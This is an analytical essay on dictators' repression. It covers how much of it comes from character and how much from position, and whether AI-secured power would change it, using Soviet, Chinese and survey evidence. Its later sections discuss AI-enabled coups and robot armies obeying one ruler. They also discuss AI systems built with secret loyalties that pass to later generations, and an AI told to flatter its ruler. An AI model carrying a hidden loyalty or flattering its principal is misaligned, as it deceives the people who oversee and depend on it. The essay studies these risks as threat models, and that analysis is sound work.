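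Khrushchev's record also suggests that position matters. As Moscow's party chief in July 1937, he proposed 8,500 people for execution under Stalin's mass operation. Twenty years later, after Vyacheslav Molotov and Georgy Malenkov tried to remove him as leader, he made Molotov ambassador to Mongolia and sent Malenkov to run a power station in Kazakhstan. His colleagues removed him in 1964 and gave him a pension. Egorov and Sonin's model would predict such leniency once rivals have begun to spare one another.

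The threats had changed too. By 1953 the Soviet Union had won the war against Germany and built an atomic bomb. Stalin's terror had left most of the people he suspected dead or frightened into silence, which may have allowed his successors to rule more gently. When Khrushchev did feel threatened, repression rose. After the Hungarian uprising of 1956, Soviet courts convicted about 3,400 people of anti-Soviet agitation in two years, more than 40% of all such convictions between 1957 and 1985.

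Brezhnev's police relied more on warnings. A police force that knows a lot about its critics has less need to shoot them, and between 1971 and 1974 the KGB knew enough to call in about 63,000 people and tell them to stop what they were doing.

Character doesn't explain the whole gap between Stalin and his successors, because Stalin had ended the mass shootings himself. But his camps were still near their fullest when he died, so his death explains the release of prisoners much better than it explains the end of the shootings.

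In China, Deng Xiaoping also behaved differently under Mao than after Mao's death. In 1957 he helped run Mao's Anti-Rightist Campaign, which punished around 550,000 people for their supposed opinions. Once Mao was dead, Deng cleared most of them, although he still said the campaign had been necessary. When protesters filled Tiananmen Square in 1989, he sent in the army. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, faced the same crowds and opposed martial law, which ended his career. The two men had somewhat different jobs, but a China led by Zhao would probably have handled the protests with less bloodshed.

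These comparisons can't isolate character, because each successor inherited a changed system. Neither Khrushchev nor Deng had his predecessor's personal control over colleagues and police. A change of ruler also doesn't usually bring such relief, and Stalin and Mao are famous partly because so much changed after they died. *When Dictators Die* finds that a dictator's death in office tends to leave the system he built in place.

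### Measuring the effect of a leader

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested whether leaders affect economic growth across many countries. They studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. Leaders often lose office when the economy is doing badly, so simply comparing growth under different leaders would be misleading. For each death, Jones and Olken compared growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after, and checked whether the change was unusually large for that country.

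Economic growth often changed after a ruler died. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. In Mozambique, where President Samora Machel died in a plane crash in 1986, growth went from −7.7% a year to 2.4%. The average change across all 57 deaths was almost zero because growth rose after some and fell after others, but the size of the changes showed that leaders mattered.

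Jones and Olken estimate that replacing an autocrat with one whose quality is one standard deviation higher raises economic growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest where no parties or legislature limited the ruler. They found no detectable effect for democratic leaders. So a ruler's own qualities matter more when his position constrains him less. If that also holds for cruelty, it may help explain why Frantz and colleagues found more repression where one man held more of the power.

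It is much harder to say which leaders were good or bad. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on economic growth, and that average growth during a leader's time in office is almost no guide to his true contribution. We should be equally careful about judging a ruler's character by the number of deaths under his rule.

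Economic growth is also a very different outcome from torture and killing. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, though wars are too rare for their method to detect much. *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim 2016) examines violence more directly, covering 162 countries between 1955 and 2004. Leaders who had come to power through revolution governed in 13% of the years studied but began 18 of the 41 mass killings.

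After adjusting for wars, instability and other conditions, Kim estimated the yearly risk of a new mass killing at 1.3% under a revolutionary leader and 0.3% under any other. Having a revolutionary leader raised the risk nearly as much as a civil conflict, which raised it from 0.3% to 1.7%. A war between states raised it from 0.5% to 3%.

The risk was also high when revolutionary leaders had been in power for 10 to 25 years, so the aftermath of revolution doesn't explain it. Kim suggests that revolutions bring to power people who are committed to remaking society, willing to take risks and used to getting results through violence. But revolutionaries also tend to command loyal, disciplined armies and parties, which are part of their position, not their character. And only revolutionary leaders whose ideology excluded some group of people were clearly more dangerous, so beliefs may matter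 more than temperament.

In *Only In It for Power and Wealth?*, Thorsen (2020) used obituaries to classify dictators' motives and concluded that the purely self-interested dictator is a myth. Her examples of rulers driven by ideology include both Julius Nyerere, the socialist president of Tanzania, and Pol Pot. A ruler who cares about more than his own survival may therefore be much better or much worse than one who doesn't.

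Some patterns in repression have little to do with the ruler's character. The political scientist James Vreeland found in 2008 that dictatorships with several legal parties tended to torture more than those with one party or none. One likely reason is that where some opposition is legal, more people test how much the regime will tolerate. The rulers' cruelty is a less likely explanation, because cruel men are hardly more likely to allow opposition parties.

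### Does the climb reward cruelty or competence?

If most dictators are malevolent, it could be because people vary enormously in how kind they are, and those willing to seize a country or the world are more likely to have dark traits. Tom Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note on what might happen if someone used AI to seize power. But he also notes that people willing to seize power often behave badly because it gets them something.

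Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks people exaggerate this selection. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), he argues that the climb to power selects mostly for competence. ("CEV" stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what someone would want if he knew more and had thought it through.) In his view, much of what looks like evil in a dictator is what anyone would have to do to keep the job. He guesses that Putin is more evil than about 90% of people, which would make him unpleasant but not rare. He adds that every nation thinks its enemies' leaders are evil, though they can't all be.

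Several readers disagreed. One wrote that plenty of people enjoy frightening others, and that the climb to power selects first for callousness. Another described acquaintances who had won scholarships for "leadership potential" and relished crushing other people's wills.

Both sides could be right about different traits. A callous person doesn't mind hurting others, while a sadistic one enjoys it. Suppose that contenders for power must win five struggles in a row, and that anyone who hesitates to hurt a rival wins less often.

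| Kind of contender | Share at the start | Chance of winning each struggle | Share of those who reach the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeamish | 90% | 40% | 54% |
| Callous | 9% | 60% | 41% |
| Sadistic | 1% | 60% | 5% |

In this example, callous people are more than four times as common at the top as they were at the start. The same is true of sadists, but only because they win as often as people who are merely callous. If sadists' cruelty scares off allies and cuts their chance of winning each struggle to 40%, they make up 0.6% of the winners, a smaller share than at the start.

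Sadists seem to make poor allies. A contender for power needs people to trust him, and rivals who expect torture will fight to the end. Saddam Hussein's elder son, Uday, was notorious for torturing athletes, and in 1988 he beat one of his father's favourite servants to death at a party. Saddam eventually favoured his quieter younger son, Qusay, although the wounds Uday suffered in a 1996 assassination attempt also hurt his chances. Caligula and Nero inherited power, so they did not need to win backers to get it.

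However, someone who enjoys beating others may fight harder for power than someone who only wants the palace. Sadists can also learn to hide their sadism. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people combine cruelty and a lack of guilt with good self-control, so they rarely come to the attention of doctors or courts. Selecting rulers for competence would not screen these people out.

Kim found that leaders who took power through coups and other irregular means short of revolution were not significantly more likely to begin mass killings than leaders who took office regularly. This is some evidence that seizing power by force does not mainly select for people who love killing.

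### When the job changes the man

A ruler's position may also shape his character. Suppose a new ruler's distress at ordering an execution counts as a loss of 10 to him, and each execution he orders halves that distress. He orders the first only in an emergency, when the benefit to him exceeds 10. He would then order a second for any benefit above 5, and a fourth for any benefit above 1.25. When the emergency ends, he is still far more willing to kill than he was before it.

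The historian Christopher Browning describes something like this in *Ordinary Men* (1992), a study of a German police battalion that shot Jews in occupied Poland. After their first massacre, in July 1942, many of the men were shaken and drank heavily. Later killings came more easily to most of them, and some grew eager, though a minority kept avoiding the shootings. A ruler who only signs lists may have less distress to overcome than men who did the shooting themselves.

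Getting used to killing is different from valuing it. A ruler may come to value it by justifying what he has done, since a man who has had innocent people shot has a strong motive to believe they were guilty, or that ruthlessness is a virtue. In the LessWrong exchange, one participant argued that much of what is wrong with the world comes from people adopting harmful conduct as a means and later defending it for its own sake.

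Stephen Kotkin makes a similar argument about Stalin in the first volume of his biography, *Stalin: Paradoxes of Power* (2014). He argues that Stalin became the person he was by building and running a dictatorship among revolutionaries who saw enemies everywhere. He rejects the theory that a brutal childhood had already made Stalin a monster before he captured the state. One example of how politics shaped Stalin is Lenin's Testament, which in 1923 called for his removal as general secretary. Kotkin doubts that Lenin dictated it, but thinks it left Stalin feeling betrayed and persecuted for years.

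Other biographers think the traits Stalin showed as ruler appeared much earlier. Robert Tucker traced his need for glory and revenge to his childhood, and Robert Service thinks he had a severe personality disorder well before he ruled. Ronald Suny, in *Stalin: Passage to Revolution* (2020), gives more weight to his years in the revolutionary underground, where informers were common and it was dangerous to trust people. At Tsaritsyn in 1918, long before he was dictator, Stalin was having people shot on thin evidence. This is evidence against the claim that supreme power first made him ruthless, but many other Bolsheviks killed just as readily in the civil war and did not go on to launch a Great Terror.

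Kotkin argues that Stalin's position had formed him, but that by 1929 nobody else in the leadership would have forced the whole peasantry onto collective farms, a policy that led to millions of deaths. If Stalin had died in the 1920s, Kotkin argues, the party would almost certainly not have done it.

Stalin's lieutenants went through much of the same experience, but it affected them differently. Khrushchev denounced many of Stalin's crimes in 1956 while keeping quiet about his own part in them, and said in retirement that he had blood on his hands. Molotov was still defending the terror in his nineties, although he had lost his power and Stalin's police had arrested his wife and sent her into exile.

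## Would AI free a ruler from the need to repress?

Stalin could not have carried out the terror without lieutenants like Khrushchev and Molotov, and he never fully trusted them. Every dictator has needed such people. Even Vladimir Putin can't collect the taxes or hold the army's guns himself, as Rob Wiblin put it in a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

AI might end a ruler's dependence on human supporters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI would let a leader replace soldiers, officials and workers with systems loyal to him alone. He would then have AI-secured power, meaning that AI systems do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and he needs few human supporters. If fear of their own supporters makes rulers cruel, a ruler who needed none might have much less reason to be cruel.

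### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots. They cite a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A ruler wouldn't have to automate his whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other units from stepping in.

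Such machines would not automatically be loyal to one man. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that they obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, without specifying which comes first. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training military AI to obey the law and splitting control of it among several officials. An elected leader might have to accept such limits, but an autocrat already controls most of the people who could impose them.

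Soldiers' reluctance to obey has often restrained rulers. Several Chinese commanders opposed using the army against the Tiananmen protesters in 1989, but robots trained only to obey would carry out such an order. Strikes would also put less pressure on a ruler if AI could do the strikers' work. Eventually the ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

### The last few supporters

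In selectorate theory, securing power with AI shrinks the winning coalition towards zero. The ruler in the earlier example had 100 units a year to spend and a selectorate of 1,000. The same formula shows what happens as he needs fewer supporters.

| Human supporters needed | Pay for each | Total pay | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 | about 10 | about 90 |
| 2 | about 5 | about 10 | about 90 |
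| 1 | about 10 | about 10 | about 90 |
| None | – | 0 | 100 |

Cutting his supporters from ten to one saves a ruler almost nothing, because a rival could offer that one person the entire first-year budget. If a single engineer could switch off the robot army, the ruler would have to pay him about as much as ten generals combined, and would have as much reason to fear him. The ruler escapes this problem only if he needs no supporters.

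AI could also solve the guardian problem, since a robot army could be strong enough to protect the ruler without trying to replace him. He would no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence. In the earlier example, his risk of losing power each year was 14% with an able security chief and 11% with a mediocre one. An AI that was as good at finding plots as the able chief, but never tried to take power itself, would leave only the 2% risk from plots it missed. The ruler could also do without rival police agencies. This assumes that the AI is loyal and that the ruler believes it is.

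Replacing human guards with robots could itself provoke violence. Suppose the generals know that a coup would have a 30% chance of success today but only 3% once the robots arrive. In Sudduth's model of purges, they would do better to attack at once. A ruler who foresees this has reason to bring in the robots slowly or secretly, or to purge the generals beforehand if they are too weak to resist. AI might therefore increase repression before reducing it.

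### The case for hope

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Oliver Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys lying, faking elections or getting rid of generals who might overthrow him. He argues that the job requires these things. If he is right, Putin would behave very differently once he could stay in power without them.

The decision rule at the start of this report supports this, because repression can't make a ruler any safer if nobody can remove him. Even a small drawback, such as mild distaste, would then stop him, unless he wants something else from repression.

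But Habryka's claim assumes more than secure power. He imagines a Putin who can also make himself wiser and learn any fact he likes. He also compares Putin's rule with a future that is shaped by inhuman values or almost empty, and Putin's rule could be better than that and still be bad for many people.

Other optimists add that AI would give rulers honest advice. Many people have died under dictators because of bad information rather than malice. In 1959 the party chief of the Soviet province of Ryazan promised to triple its meat deliveries in a year. Officials met the target partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which crippled later production. The party chief killed himself. An AI adviser with no career to protect could have told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the promise was impossible.

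Abundance could also let a ruler provide for everyone by giving up a much smaller share of his wealth. Suppose that keeping everyone in comfort takes 60 units a year, and that a selfish ruler will give away only 0.1% of his income. If his income is 100 units, he gives 0.1, which helps hardly anyone. If AI raises it to 100,000 units, he gives 100, which is enough for everyone to live well.

The boldest claim is that secure power would improve the ruler himself. The argument is that past rulers had to compete with people who might kill them and their families, which rewarded ruthlessness and made trust dangerous. A ruler without rivals could listen to critics calmly and might have centuries to reconsider his values. On this view, most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and their goodwill would prevail once they had nothing to fear. One optimist who makes this argument puts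 the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10% under the people most likely to gain control, but is very unsure.

Nobody can check this estimate against history, because no ruler has ever been that secure. Maner and Mead's experiments give it a little support, since leaders who wanted to dominate undermined their groups only when their position was insecure. Frantz and colleagues found that repression rises with personal power, which is evidence against the estimate, but personalist dictators still have much to fear. Even if the estimate is right, a 1% to 10% chance is a serious risk when the victims could not remove the ruler and he might never die.

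### Would a safe ruler listen and learn?

Critics reply that people have usually fared worse when rulers had more power over them. Leopold II, for example, had more power over the Congolese than over Belgians and treated them far worse. Optimists answer that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with AI would not need forced labour. Critics point to Native Americans, whose land the United States wanted much more than their work. Optimists reply that a ruler with almost unlimited wealth would not need to take anyone's land.

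That last answer is convincing only if the ruler has no serious rivals. If several rulers have powerful AI, each will want more land, energy and computer chips than the others, and whoever spends most on his people may fall behind. Some optimists accept this and conclude that one person controlling the most powerful AI would be safer than many people having it, because they expect that someone would otherwise use AI to build a weapon that nobody could stop. Their critics would rather spread AI widely, because they expect defences to improve along with weapons and want ordinary people to keep some means of resistance.

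Honest advice helps only a ruler who wants it. People around Nero could have told him the truth about his singing, but he rewarded those who praised it. A ruler could likewise order his AI to agree with him. Optimists reply that flattery is harder to believe when he knows he asked for it. But he could give the order once and forget it, or ask for something that sounds more respectable, such as an adviser who shares his values. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in open debate. A dictator doesn't have to defend his views and need never hear an opposing one.

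Comfort may not make him wiser either. People often change their values because failure, conflict or guilt forces them to. One critic imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and meets no difficulty unless he requests it. Few people would expect that child to grow into a good adult. A grown man with unlimited power could ask an AI to help him mature, but he could just as easily ask for endless entertainment or complete certainty in his religion.

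Optimists have a good reply, which is that the ruler need not become a better person. If he cares about other people even slightly more than he wants them to suffer, he can tell the AI to make their lives better and do nothing more himself. The hopeful argument then rests on much weaker assumptions, but it depends almost entirely on what the ruler wanted when he took power.

### Domination, admiration and belief

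A ruler who enjoys dominating people would still have a reason to harm them even if he were perfectly safe. MacAskill fears that such a ruler might torture his enemies for entertainment.

Habryka accepts that some rulers might do this to people they hate, but thinks such cruelty would stay small compared with everything else they did. A ruler with a thousand enemies he hates can torture them all, but has little reason to create billions more victims. Habryka adds that if the ruler only wants someone to terrorise, an AI could build him a convincing victim that feels nothing.

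One of Habryka's readers answered that a selfish ruler might not bother to create a flourishing civilisation either. Such a ruler might keep only a small society around himself, in which everyone lives or dies at his whim. There might then be few victims, but they would be a large share of the people alive. An artificial victim might not satisfy a sadist who wants to know that the suffering is real.

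Admiration is a more common desire, and it seems easier to satisfy without cruelty. Habryka thinks Putin probably loves being admired, and that his admirers' suffering adds nothing to that pleasure and may even spoil it. A ruler might win admiration most easily by giving people very good lives. But people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, and a ruler who could not bear mockery might punish it even if it posed no danger. Saparmurat Niyazov, the president of Turkmenistan until 2006, renamed January after himself and made schools teach from a book he had written, though neither step did much to protect him from a coup.

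AI could let a ruler avoid the conflict altogether. MacAskill expects that a future dictator could design new people, or AI beings with minds, to approve of him. The dictator would not need to watch or arrest anyone, because he would know that nobody would rebel. There would be no repression by this report's definition, but only because his subjects could never have wanted anything other than his rule.

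Beliefs may be a greater danger than sadism. A ruler who thinks homosexuality is a disease, or that he must create a new kind of human being, can feel completely safe and still force treatment or re-education on millions. Kim's findings on revolutionary leaders and mass killing are consistent with this. Habryka expects a well-informed ruler would give up false beliefs. But some cruel aims don't depend on a factual mistake. As one reader pointed out, a zealot might want sinners to suffer because he thinks a just world requires it, and might still want this after he stopped believing in God.

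### Losing the reason to provide

The hopeful argument assumes that a ruler with AI would not depend on people, but rulers have also looked after people because they depended on them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states care about citizens because citizens produce revenue and can affect who holds power. AI that replaced workers and soldiers would remove both reasons.

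A ruler's motives for helping workers and for repressing them can disappear together. Suppose he can build clinics to keep workers healthy and raise his tax revenue, and can arrest strike leaders to keep the factories running.

| | What the ruler pays | What he gains if he needs workers | What he gains if AI does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building clinics | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Arresting strike leaders | 1 | 4 | 0 |

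A ruler who needs workers pays for clinics to keep them healthy and arrests them when they strike. A ruler who has AI to do the work does neither, unless he wants healthy subjects or punished strikers for their own sake. The optimists are right that abundance would make generosity cheap, but it would also make cruelty cheap. If the ruler's income is 100,000 units, he will hardly notice spending 2 units on clinics or 1 unit on arrests, so even a mild preference may decide what he does.

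Davidson makes a similar point about whole countries in the 80,000 Hours interview. Industrialisation made an educated and free population an advantage in competition between states, which helped democracy spread. He expects AI to reverse this, because a country's strength would no longer depend on its people's health or skills.

Oil states are the closest existing comparison. According to figures in *The Intelligence Curse*, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had natural resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for taxing AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but these figures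 show that this is wrong about Oman.

A ruler who doesn't need his people's taxes may still provide for them, but Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine draw on, argue that how much he provides depends on the threats he faces. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970 in the middle of a Marxist-led rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over. If fear explains much of his generosity, a ruler whom AI had made safe would lack that reason too.

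Fear of the public has had this effect elsewhere. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models an elite that gives the public just enough to prevent a revolution. It cites evidence that, between 1820 and 1938, European states extended the vote when revolution seemed more likely. In the 1880s Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany, hoping to win over supporters of the socialist party he had banned. If revolution became impossible, the elite in such a model would have no reason to give anything.

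AI could also be worse than oil in this respect. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers some reason to educate people for other work, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. Drago and Laine's hopeful example is Norway, which gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and where nearly everyone has a high standard of living. But Norwegians could already vote their governments out when oil companies found the first large field in 1969. The order matters because people who can already remove a government can demand a share of new wealth. *Position* likewise urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to share the money.

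If a ruler no longer needed people to stay in power, whether he treated them kindly or cruelly would therefore depend far more on his own wishes. They would be safer from purges and preventive arrests, but would lose most of their power to bargain for food, medicine or freedom. Those who had lost their jobs to AI could be in particular danger from neglect, because their only income might be what the ruler chose to give them.

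### Would AI end the succession problem?

A ruler with a perfectly loyal robot army would still grow old, though AI might speed up research into slowing or stopping ageing. MacAskill also imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and ruled indefinitely.

If a ruler stopped ageing, his supporters would no longer have to prepare for his death, and he would not have to pay them more as his health failed. But if he still depended on human supporters, his heirs could become more dangerous. In Tullock's example, a 30-year-old son waits because he expects to inherit at 45. If his father will never die, the son can take power only by overthrowing him.

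A longer life would also give the ruler more to lose. Suppose each year in power is worth 1 unit to him, and arresting some critics would cut his risk of losing power by a tenth of a percentage point. The arrests are then worth 0.01 units if he expects to rule for 10 more years, and 1 unit if he expects to rule for 1,000. If their drawbacks amount to 0.5 units, only the ageless ruler arrests the critics. Stopping ageing therefore reduces repression only if the ruler's risk of losing power also falls almost to zero.

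Copies of the ruler might not solve the problem either. A copy of Stalin would have Stalin's ambition and his suspicion of colleagues, and each copy might want to be the one in charge. They would cooperate only if they cared more about Stalin's aims than about which of them gave the orders.

A ruler could tell his AI to enforce his wishes after his death. That might reassure a man like Mao, who may have feared what his successors would do. MacAskill thinks AI could enforce a set of rules indefinitely, using stored copies of the original system to check that later versions had not changed.

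In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted an earlier version of this argument. He points out that cities, firms and nations can last for centuries while their values change a great deal, and that software decays even though it never dies. A ruler who lived for 300 years might also come to want things his younger self would have hated.

If the ruler does die and leaves a person in charge, AI will only have postponed the succession problem. Whoever inherited command of the machines would gain far more than Khrushchev or Deng did, because nobody could remove him afterwards. Rivals would have more reason than ever to fight for the position, and a mild ruler could not be sure that the next one would be mild.

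## Could AI make a ruler more suspicious?

Even a ruler whom nobody could remove might keep repressing people if he didn't believe he was safe. AI surveillance may not give him the certainty it seems to offer. It can search every citizen's messages, purchases and movements for signs of disloyalty, but it mostly produces estimates of who might be dangerous, and some of those estimates are wrong.

### Ten threats among a million people

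A system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off, above which the police treat someone as a suspect. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice of cut-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If it is too low, the police go after many harmless people and make enemies of them and their families, but if it is too high, real opponents escape notice.

The dilemma is worst when real threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably find all ten, but it will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Anyone it flags has only about a one in a thousand chance of being a threat.

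They argue that better AI can't solve this, because no amount of processing power changes the arithmetic of rare events. The arithmetic is right for a system that is 99% accurate, but accuracy can improve. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the ruler loses 1,000 if he overlooks a real threat.

| Accuracy | Real threats found | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat | Expected loss from ignoring him |
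|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 99.9% | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 99.99% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% | 91 |
| 99.999% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% | 500 |

A second check would also help. Human police can't investigate 10,000 people quickly, but AI investigators might be able to. If they were also 99% accurate, only about 100 harmless people would remain on the list. This works only if the investigators make different mistakes from the first system. If both treat a phone call to a relative abroad as suspicious, the second check will repeat the errors of the first.

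There are better reasons to doubt that accuracy could get close to perfect. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people adapt by using code words or leaving their phones at home, so a system keeps learning signs that opponents have already stopped giving. Many future rebels also haven't decided to rebel yet. A man who will join a protest next spring if the police shoot his cousin has no plan today for a system to detect.

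Improving a system's accuracy can also increase arrests before it reduces them. Suppose the ruler loses 5 from each arrest. With the 99% system, he expects to lose only 1 by ignoring a person on the list, so he arrests nobody. With the 99.9% system, he expects to lose 10, so he arrests all of the roughly 1,010 people on its list. The number of harmless people he arrests falls only as accuracy improves further.

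A ruler will also act on weaker suspicion when repression does him less harm. If he loses only 0.1 by having a computer cancel someone's train ticket or freeze their bank account, he will do this to all 10,000 people on the first list. Stalin followed the same logic when he killed people who were almost certainly harmless, though these measures are milder.

They are not always mild. In one week of June 2017, a police data system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in the south of Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. According to a police bulletin in the *China Cables*, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, officials sent 15,683 to camps for "education and training" and detained another 706 as criminals. The dilemma restrains a ruler only if his victims or their sympathisers can hurt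 him. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect public anger to hurt a ruler who overreaches like this, but the people of Xinjiang had almost no way to express any.

Overreach did seem to backfire in China during the covid pandemic. The government gave people a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, protests against covid controls broke out in several cities, and in December the government lifted many of the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings "threshold whiplash". But the protesters were also angry about the lockdowns, which would have been unpopular even if every code had been correct.

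### What surveillance has done so far

Most of the detailed evidence comes from China, and from systems much simpler than today's AI. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, studied the Golden Shield Project, which connected police databases to identity scanners in hotels, stations and internet cafés, and later to street cameras. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted his local police, who could stop him. Counties completed their systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties with a system to changes in counties without one.

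Local security spending rose by about 4% to 12% more in counties that had the first phase. Where the cameras went in, the number of known political prisoners almost doubled, though from only about one per county every eight years. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with surveillance. Xu argues that a government that can't tell its committed opponents from mild critics has to keep everyone fairly content. Once it can identify the opponents, it can lock them up and spend less on the rest.

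Xu also considered whether the police had lowered their threshold for calling someone a radical. Most of the people they arrested over online activity seem to have used the internet to organise opposition, and the results held with all internet-related cases left out. So the police were probably finding more real opponents. But a database of known political prisoners is likely to miss many harmless people whom the police questioned, followed or held for a few days.

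By 2017 the two groups of counties had similar numbers of political prisoners again. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide. A ruler would badly want to know which, but he couldn't find out from the arrest figures.

Facial recognition seems to reduce unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that Chinese police bought more of it in the three months after local protests. Police bought most where unrest was likely anyway, which would make a simple comparison of places with and without the technology misleading, so the researchers looked at what happened when the weather favoured protest. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both the technology and cameras cut it by about half. AI bought by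 other local agencies made no clear difference.

After buying the technology, police departments also hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is early evidence that AI can replace some of the people a ruler depends on.

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) compared dictatorships around the world in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*. They found that digital repression, which includes censorship, internet shutdowns and online surveillance, went with a lower risk of protest but more torture and imprisonment. They conclude that dictators have kept their older methods and use digital tools to make them more effective. It is hard to be sure what causes what, because a frightened regime may increase digital repression, torture and imprisonment at the same time.

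Gohdes (2023), in *Repression in the Digital Age*, argues that online controls shape how states use force. She found that government forces in Syria's civil war killed more selectively where people had internet access, which made them easier to monitor, and more indiscriminately where they did not.

Researchers disagree about how well the public tolerates being watched. In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu said that digital surveillance deters political participation and can expand quickly without much resistance, because people find it less intrusive than human informers. For *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran survey experiments with over 2,000 people in China, telling some of them how the state uses surveillance for political control. But they found that people weighed the risks and benefits of each technology, and could reject some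 kinds while accepting others. Chen and Zhan also argue, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, that surveillance makes people more obedient in everyday life, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reconsider how likely they are to be punished.

Iran's experience suggests that surveillance is of limited use against mass anger. After the 2022 protests, the regime installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the headscarf law, but many women kept breaking it. Nor did the cameras prevent the mass protests of January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI is good at recognising people the police already suspect but much worse at predicting who will become a threat.

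### Learning the ruler's own fears

Successful surveillance can worsen the dictator's dilemma. When people know that cameras are recording them, they may hide their discontent, so a ruler can't judge their loyalty from a calm street any better than from forced cheers.

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make this problem worse. Autocrats lack the criticism that elections and a free press provide, and AI may look like a substitute. But the systems learn from data the regime has already distorted, so their output can repeat the ruler's own assumptions while appearing to be independent findings.

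According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials may hide trouble when the leadership demands stability and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. Companies also have reason to overstate the reliability of the surveillance systems they sell.

Suppose two districts of equal size each contain ten plotters. The ruler distrusts people in the north, so he sends 80 of his 100 agents there and 20 to the south. Each agent makes one arrest a year. A system trained on the arrest records will rate northerners as four times as dangerous as southerners. If the ruler then moves ten more agents from the south to the north, the next year's records will make northerners look nine times as dangerous, although nothing about them has changed.

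Stalin's police files would have misled a computer in the same way. They included confessions to spying that Poles had made under torture, so a system trained on them would have treated a Polish surname as strong evidence of espionage.

A more capable AI could avoid this mistake by correcting for the rise in arrests wherever agents go. It could also check a governor's reports against satellite images, food prices and electricity use. The feedback problem is therefore a strong objection to systems that only score people from past records, but a weaker one to AI that can check those records against other evidence.

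Even an honest and capable AI can't recover information that nobody has revealed. If people hide their opinions well enough, it may have to tell the ruler that it doesn't know who is loyal.

The truth could also alarm him. Suppose the AI correctly reports that 12 of his 40 generals would prefer someone else in charge. None of them is plotting, and most never will. But the ruler, who once had only vague doubts, now knows which generals they are and may decide to arrest all 12.

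The ruler also has to believe what the AI tells him. If it reports that a general is loyal, the general may be loyal, or someone may have tampered with the AI.

### Who controls the machines?

A ruler who replaces his generals with AI has to trust the people who build and maintain it. Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought warn that AI systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve one master while working for another. The head of an AI company could order his systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which could pass it on to later ones until it reached the robots guarding the ruler. Officials or foreign governments might plant one too, and hackers might take over military systems that had been loyal.

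A hidden loyalty could defeat the old coup-proofing method of dividing the military among several commanders. In the earlier example, a coup needed three commanders, each with a 30% chance of joining, so plotters had less than a 3% chance of getting all three. If three robot armies run on the same AI, and there is a 30% chance that someone has corrupted it, the chance that all three will turn on the ruler together is also 30%.

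If he bought each army's AI from a different company, and the companies were independent, the risk of losing all three armies would fall back below 3%. But the chance that at least one army was disloyal would be 66%, so he would have more reason to suspect someone even though he was much safer.

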